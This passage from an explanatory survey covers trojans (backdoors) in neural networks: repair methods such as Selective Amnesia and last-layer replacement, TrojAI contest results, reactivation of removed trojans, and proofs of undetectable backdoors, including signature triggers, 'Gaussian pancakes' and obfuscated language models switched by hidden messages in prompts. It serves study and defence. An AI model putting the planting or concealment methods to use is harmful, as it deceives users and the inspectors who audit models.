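Fine-tuning on clean data changes a well-trained network very little because the network's loss on that data is already small. Selective Amnesia makes the loss large on purpose. The defender trains the network on a few clean images with random wrong labels, drawing new wrong labels for each pass. This continues until accuracy falls below a threshold (20% for a task with ten classes), by which point the network has largely lost both its normal task and the trojan. The defender then trains it on clean images with correct labels, which brings back only the normal task. Relearning is fast because the wrong labels mainly change the layers near the output, while the earlier layers still detect useful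 features.

Zhu and colleagues used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for relearning (50 and 5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They repaired 12 networks, each with two different trojans. Attack success rates fell from nearly 100% to at most 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points. Clean-label trojans were harder to remove, but their success rates still fell below 10%.

The method needs clean data similar to what the model will handle in use, and it assumes the attacker can't poison this data. With only 0.1% of the training data for both steps, the score on CIFAR-10 was still about 85%.

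### Replacing the last layer

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) uses neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in a classifier's training. If training continues after the network gets every training example right, the last layer's weights become symmetrical. Each class has its own weight vector, and these vectors end up equally long and as far apart as possible, with a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1) between any two of the K classes. With three classes, they point 120 degrees apart.

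A trojan disturbs the symmetry because it treats one class differently from the rest. In trojaned CIFAR-10 networks, the target class's arrow was consistently shorter than the others. The defender therefore replaces the last layer with a random set of perfectly symmetrical arrows, freezes it, and fine-tunes the other layers on clean data.

Gu, Javidi and colleagues compared this with other methods on two CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer. They implanted one trojan by BadNets-style poisoning and the other with a computed trigger, as in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. These are the attack success rates in per cent after repair with 5% of the training data:

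| Method | Poisoning, ResNet | Poisoning, transformer | Computed trigger, ResNet | Computed trigger, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 87.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 | 20.5 | 3.1 | 100 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.0 | 0.3 | 41.1 | 2.3 |
| NAD | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 100 |
| New last layer | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

A method that works on one network can fail completely on another. Neural Cleanse's average of 41.1% has a standard deviation of 48 points over ten runs, so the method probably removed the trojan in some runs and left it almost intact in others. The transformer results come from single runs, and the researchers adjusted the older methods only lightly for transformers.

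Replacing the last layer of the ResNet slightly raised clean accuracy, to about 92%. On the poisoned transformer, clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.0%, or to 87.6% with only 1% of the training data. The method also did worse when the trigger was a photo filter that blurs and greys the whole image. The attack still worked 14.9% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 85.4%.

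### The TrojAI removal contests

In 2024, the TrojAI programme tested removal methods on image classifiers and language models. NIST, which ran the evaluation, gave each team's software a mix of trojaned and clean models and then tested the results on clean and triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues define the main score, Fidelity, as

(attack success rate before − after) / attack success rate before × accuracy after / accuracy before

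Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 90% to 18% and clean accuracy from 80% to 76%. The first factor is the share of the attack success rate removed, 72/90 = 0.8, and the second is the share of clean accuracy kept, 76/80 = 0.95. Fidelity is their product, 0.76. For a model that never had a trojan, the first factor counts as 1, so a method that changes nothing scores 0 on every trojaned model and 1 on every clean one.

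For images, simple weight pruning scored 0.52. The best method scored 0.97 (0.94 elsewhere in the same report) and left an attack success rate of 7%. It uses a second network to compare each input's activations with those of 300 reference images and correct the input's activations while the model runs, so the trojan stays in the weights. The research institute SRI trained this second network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, so the method needs many example models as well as clean images.

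The scores for language models were much lower. The accuracy measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. These are four of the seven listed submissions:

| Submission | Attack success rate after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
| Example entry | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
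| Lowest attack success rate | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

The leaderboard averages imply that four in seven of the models were trojaned, so a method that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. The best submission scored only slightly higher. The submission that weakened the trojans most also reduced the models' accuracy to chance.

Other work on language models has been more encouraging. *CROW* (2025) builds on the observation that a trigger makes a model's activations change abruptly from one layer to the next. It fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset while slightly disturbing the activations and penalising such changes. This greatly reduced attack success rates in models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and the defender did not need to know the trigger.

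### Why a low attack success rate is weak evidence

Reese and colleagues conclude that removal methods can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be certain a model is completely clean. In the contests, NIST knew the triggers, but a real defender can test only triggers they have recovered or guessed, and those may differ from the attacker's.

For example, suppose the toy classifier's trigger has two pixels, each with a weight of −8. Trigger inversion looks for the smallest pattern that works, so it finds only the first pixel. Retraining on that pattern raises the first weight to, say, −2. A stop sign with the first pixel bright now scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the trojan appears to be gone. But with both pixels bright, it scores 5 − 2 − 8 = −5, so the attacker's real trigger still works.

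A network can pass a test with the real trigger and still contain the trojan. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024), Zhu, Liang and Wu examined networks after several removal methods had lowered the attack success rate. They found that much of the trojan remained, and that small, carefully computed changes to the original trigger could reactivate it. Reese and colleagues also point out that a trigger similar to the original can activate a trojan.

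A removed trojan can also come back. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that repaired networks quickly relearned the trojan when fine-tuned on a very small number of poisoned examples. The paper attributes this to repairs that leave the weights too close to those of the trojaned network. If a repair only weakens the link between a trigger detector and the target output, a little poisoned data can strengthen that link again. But the attacker needs another chance to poison the training data, which they may get if the user keeps fine-tuning on text from the web.

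### When to discard the model

Training a small network from scratch is safer than repairing it and can be quick. Zhu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network from scratch on a full clean dataset in about three hours, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. Repair with Selective Amnesia took about 0.2 hours and gave 91.4% accuracy. Someone who has all the data would save less than three hours by repairing the network, and some of the trojan might remain. Repair is much more attractive with only 10% of the data, because training from scratch then gave 71.8% accuracy.

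Most users can't retrain a large language model from scratch, but they can often replace it. If the suspect part is an adapter, they can delete it and keep the base model. If the suspect model is a modified copy of one they trust, they can download the original and repeat their own fine-tuning. Replacing the model is harder when only the suspect publisher has the data or skill to make it.

If the model has to stay in use, Reese and colleagues suggest combining removal with a lightweight filter that rejects suspicious inputs. The defender can study the rejected inputs later and use them to correct the model. If some contain the attacker's real trigger, the defender can retrain the model on that trigger instead of a guess at it.

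## Can a trojan be undetectable in principle?

The detectors and repair methods described so far look for particular traces, such as a small trigger or a few large weights, and an attacker who knows the method can try to avoid leaving them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can defeat every possible detector at once for some kinds of model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

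In their example, a bank pays a company to train a network that approves loans. The company plants a trojan, then sells applicants advice on which digits to change in their applications to get approved.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares honest training, which produces a clean network h, with the attacker's procedure, which produces a trojaned network h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn an input x into a slightly different input x′ for which h̃ gives the output they want. Unlike a sticker, the change can be different for every input.

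A test is any program that examines a network and answers "trojaned" or "clean". The trojan is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

| P(test answers "trojaned" for h̃) − P(test answers "trojaned" for h) |

is negligible. Both terms refer to a number n, such as the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and a quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The definition therefore ignores tests that try every possible key, which would take 2¹²⁸ attempts for a key of 128 bits.

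This standard is very strict. A trojan would fail it if a test flagged 6% of trojaned networks and 5% of clean ones at every key length, even though such a test would be useless for checking a model.

Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the network. White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee because it also covers tests that read all the weights and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with the first formal definition.

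### A signature as the trigger

The first construction uses digital signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with a public one. In a secure scheme, no efficient program can forge a signature without the private key, except with negligible probability, even after seeing many signed messages. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

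The attacker treats each input as having three parts: a message m, a target output t and a space s for a signature. The trojaned network computes

h̃(m, t, s) = t, if s is a valid signature on (m, t)

h̃(m, t, s) = h(m, t, s), otherwise

To trigger the trojan, the attacker writes the output they want into t, signs m and t together, and puts the signature in s. In a photo, a 512-bit signature could go in the lowest bits of 512 brightness values, changing each by at most 1 out of 255.

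The proof that no black-box test can detect this trojan works by turning a successful tester into a forger:

1. The trojaned and clean networks give the same answer to every input that doesn't contain a valid signature.
2. A tester who never queries an input with a valid signature therefore gets the same answers from both networks and can only guess which is which.
3. A tester who does noticeably better than guessing must sometimes query an input that contains a valid signature.
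4. A would-be forger can build the trojaned network from the clean one and the public key, let the tester query it, and check every query with the public key. One of the queries will sometimes contain a valid signature.
5. The forger now has a signature made without the private key, which contradicts the assumption that the scheme is secure.

Clean accuracy stays the same because an ordinary input has a negligible chance of containing a valid signature. Someone who intercepts a triggered loan application can't use it to make another, because its signature is valid only for that application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

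Someone who reads the weights could still notice the trojan. The network has to contain the calculation that checks signatures, and in the simplest version this sits beside the original network, with a switch at the end that chooses between their outputs. An inspector who recognised the calculation could cut it out, but couldn't find a triggered input, because the network contains only the public key. Trigger inversion would therefore fail even with full access to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a signature check that takes only four layers and might look more like a trained network, but they don't prove that it is hard to recognise.

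Fine-tuning may not remove the trojan either, because the signature check outputs "no" on every clean input, which leaves training nothing to correct. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be made completely resistant to fine-tuning by running three copies of it and taking the majority output. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy, which cannot change the majority, so the gradient is zero for every weight. A user who fine-tuned such a network would notice that nothing had changed.

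### Hiding the key in random numbers

The second construction is undetectable even to a white-box tester. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which training sets only the last layer of a network with one hidden layer. For an input x, hidden neuron i computes

cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. These numbers stay fixed. Training chooses a weight wᵢ for each neuron, and the network picks one of two classes according to the sign of the weighted sum

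Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The attacker chooses a secret key k, a list of numbers as long as the input, most of them zero. They draw each gᵢ from a distribution that makes gᵢ · k very close to half an odd number, such as −1.5 or 2.5. Everything else follows the honest procedure.

To trigger the trojan, the attacker adds k to the input. Suppose gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1 for some neuron, so the neuron outputs cos(36°) = 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 2.5, adding k raises 0.1 to 2.6, and the output becomes cos(936°) = −0.81. Every neuron's output changes sign in the same way, so the weighted sum also changes sign and the network picks the other class. This works whatever weights training produced, as long as the sum wasn't too close to zero.

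The lists gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of k, which is why mathematicians call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows k can see the layers immediately. Without k, a tester would have to find one direction in a space with as many dimensions as the input has numbers. The layers are so close together that the variance along k is almost normal, so a method like spectral signatures, which looks for directions of unusual variance, wouldn't find that direction.

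The proof assumes that no efficient program can tell such layered lists from ordinary random ones. Telling them apart is a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the hardness of lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A test that could tell the finished networks apart would also solve this problem, because anyone could take lists of unknown origin, train the last layer on top of them and run the test on the result.

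The theorem holds even if the last layer comes from a training method designed to resist adversarial examples. An efficient white-box test therefore can't certify that such a network is robust, because it can't distinguish the network from a trojaned version that has an adversarial example near almost every input.

### Which networks the proof covers

The random-feature result covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a hidden layer of neurons that replace negative numbers with zero, using a different hardness assumption. They leave open whether either trojan could survive if the user then trained the hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs a known distribution of honest weights for the trojan to imitate, and that nobody can write down this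 distribution for a pretrained network.

The trigger is also easy to copy. Anyone who has both an original input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get k, and then use k on any input.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make a more serious criticism of the random-feature construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They find that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so by this measure the trojan, though hidden, gives the attacker no extra power.

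One construction works for deep networks and gives the attacker a provable advantage. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input to fewer numbers, the inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The attacker knows a secret list of numbers, z, that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. However, the attacker can't choose a target output, so this isn't a trojan in the sense used here.

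It is also undetectable in a different sense, because even a tester with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers to m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. This guarantee is stronger in that it doesn't limit the tester's computing power, but weaker because an advantage of 0.1 is far from negligible.

Researchers have also tried to extend the theory to ordinary trained networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proves undetectability only in an idealised setting. In its experiments, defences that inspect or modify the weights did not work against the trojan, but the paper gives no full white-box proof. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed.

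### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows that a trojan in a deep network can be undetectable even with white-box access, assuming honest developers scramble, or obfuscate, every network before release. They would do this to protect trade secrets and private training data. The attacker then only has to hide the trojan among other scrambled networks.

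The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Kalavasis and colleagues convert the network into a circuit of simple logic operations, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network.

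A trojaned program doesn't give the same outputs as a clean one, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly. To get around this, the attacker uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer number that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one. The attacker picks a secret seed of, say, 128 bits and puts the resulting 256-bit number, r, in the program. The trojan activates if the lowest bits of the input contain a seed that generates r.

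Suppose r were random instead. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values of r but only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the chance that any seed generates r is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. Almost certainly, no input could then activate the trojan, and the program would give the same outputs as the clean one, so their obfuscated versions would be indistinguishable. Since no efficient test can distinguish a random r from one generated from a seed, the real trojaned version must also be indistinguishable from the clean one. The attacker can add a signature check to stop other people from reusing the trigger.

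For language models, the released program contains both an honest model and a malicious one, and a message hidden in the prompt switches between them. Text has no low-order bits to hide the message in, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume that some function can conceal it in ordinary writing, for example as a pattern of deliberate typos. This version has no signature check, so anyone who learns the hidden message can reuse it.

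The result is a long way from practice. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far too inefficient to use. They also object that even the honest networks must contain obfuscated circuits, unlike the networks people normally train. A buyer could refuse an obfuscated network. Kalavasis and colleagues concede that random noise in the lowest bits, or a second language model that corrects typos, would stop the attacks they describe, though they expect modified attacks could get past these defences.

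### When a trigger looks like a natural feature

Poisoned training data raises a problem unrelated to cryptography. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the structure of the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

Suppose 50 of the horse photos in a dataset have a photographer's watermark in the corner, and no other photos do. A network may learn that the watermark means "horse". An attacker who wanted the watermark as a trigger could have added it to the same 50 photos and produced the same dataset. No algorithm can tell from the data alone which happened, however much computing power it has. Networks do learn such shortcuts without any attack. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds.

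A detector for poisoned data therefore has to rely on some assumption about the attack. The spectral signatures method, for example, relies on poisoned examples having clearly different activations from clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and derive a detection algorithm with guarantees under that assumption. The guarantees don't apply if a natural feature is stronger. In the watermark case, a developer may not need to know who added the watermark, since they would probably want the network to ignore it either way.

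### Removing a trojan without finding it

An undetectable trojan may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the network's outputs over many random points near the input. If these points spread much further than the trigger moves the input, the points around the original input and those around the triggered input mostly overlap, so the two averages are nearly equal and the trigger has little effect. The proof needs no assumptions about the network, which may be malicious, but it assumes that the correct answers change smoothly with the input. Otherwise, averaging would make the network less accurate.

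The defender also needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A little noise would break the simplest signature trojan, because a single wrong bit makes a signature invalid. But an attacker who expects noise can make larger changes or add an error-correcting code, which recovers the signature even if some of its bits are wrong. More noise would counter this, but would also make the network less accurate on clean inputs.

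Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use an idea called random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs. A linear function f shows how this works, because for any r

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose a model meant to compute f is wrong on 1% of inputs, including every triggered one. To find f(x), the defender picks r at random, queries the model on x + r and r instead of x, and combines the two answers. If the inputs wrap around like the hours on a clock, each query on its own is equally likely to be any input, even if x contains the trigger. Each answer therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the combined result is right at least 98% of the time for every x. The defender can make this more reliable by repeating it with new values of r and taking the most common result.

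The defender needs only black-box access and never finds out whether the model had a trojan. But the method depends on being able to calculate the correct answer for one input from the answers for random inputs. No known formula does this for a photo of a stop sign, and a network trained on photos isn't accurate on random images anyway.

### Defence and learning

Christiano and colleagues connect defence with learning in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They define defence as a game in which the trigger is an input picked at random. The attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer for the trigger but the same answer for almost all other inputs. The defender receives a function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can succeed with high probability.

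If a class of functions is easy to learn, it is also easy to defend against trojans. The defender can label fresh random inputs with the suspect function, train a new model on them and compare the two on the input being checked. Suppose 1,000 examples are enough to learn the function, and the attacker has changed its answer for one input in a million. The chance that any of the 1,000 labels is wrong is at most 0.1%, so the new model almost certainly learns the original function. Since the trigger is a random input, the new model is probably right about it, and its disagreement with the suspect function exposes the trojan.

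Christiano and colleagues show that without limits on computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning. When both sides must be efficient, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is still impossible for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

These results depend on the trigger being random, but real attackers don't choose triggers at random. In *BadNets*, the trigger was a sticker that hardly ever appears on ordinary signs. A new model trained on ordinary signs might give an unreliable answer for a sign with the sticker, so a disagreement between it and the suspect model would prove little.

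### What real attackers can use

These theorems rule out an efficient test that catches every trojan in a sufficiently rich class of models, but they don't imply that trojans built in other ways are hard to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted trojans in language models by ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't guarantee undetectability, and their scanner found most of them. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful way of detecting trojans in the TrojAI programme.

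A trojan can be very hard to find even when no one has proved it undetectable. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex networks, where a trojan's effect on the weights is too small to stand out statistically. They also consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models. Better methods could overcome these practical limits.

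The signature trojan is probably the easiest of the provable constructions to use, because it doesn't need an unusual network. A company that offers a model only through an online service could put the signature check in the surrounding software and leave the network unchanged. Customers couldn't detect the trojan by querying the model, so they would have to trust the company or have someone inspect its systems.

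For random features, the customer can check how the network was trained instead of examining the trained network. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that let a company prove it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. The proof must also cover the random numbers, since they are the only thing the attacker tampers with in this construction. The customer could supply these numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also doesn't help customers who hire a company for its expertise, because they have no agreed procedure to check against.
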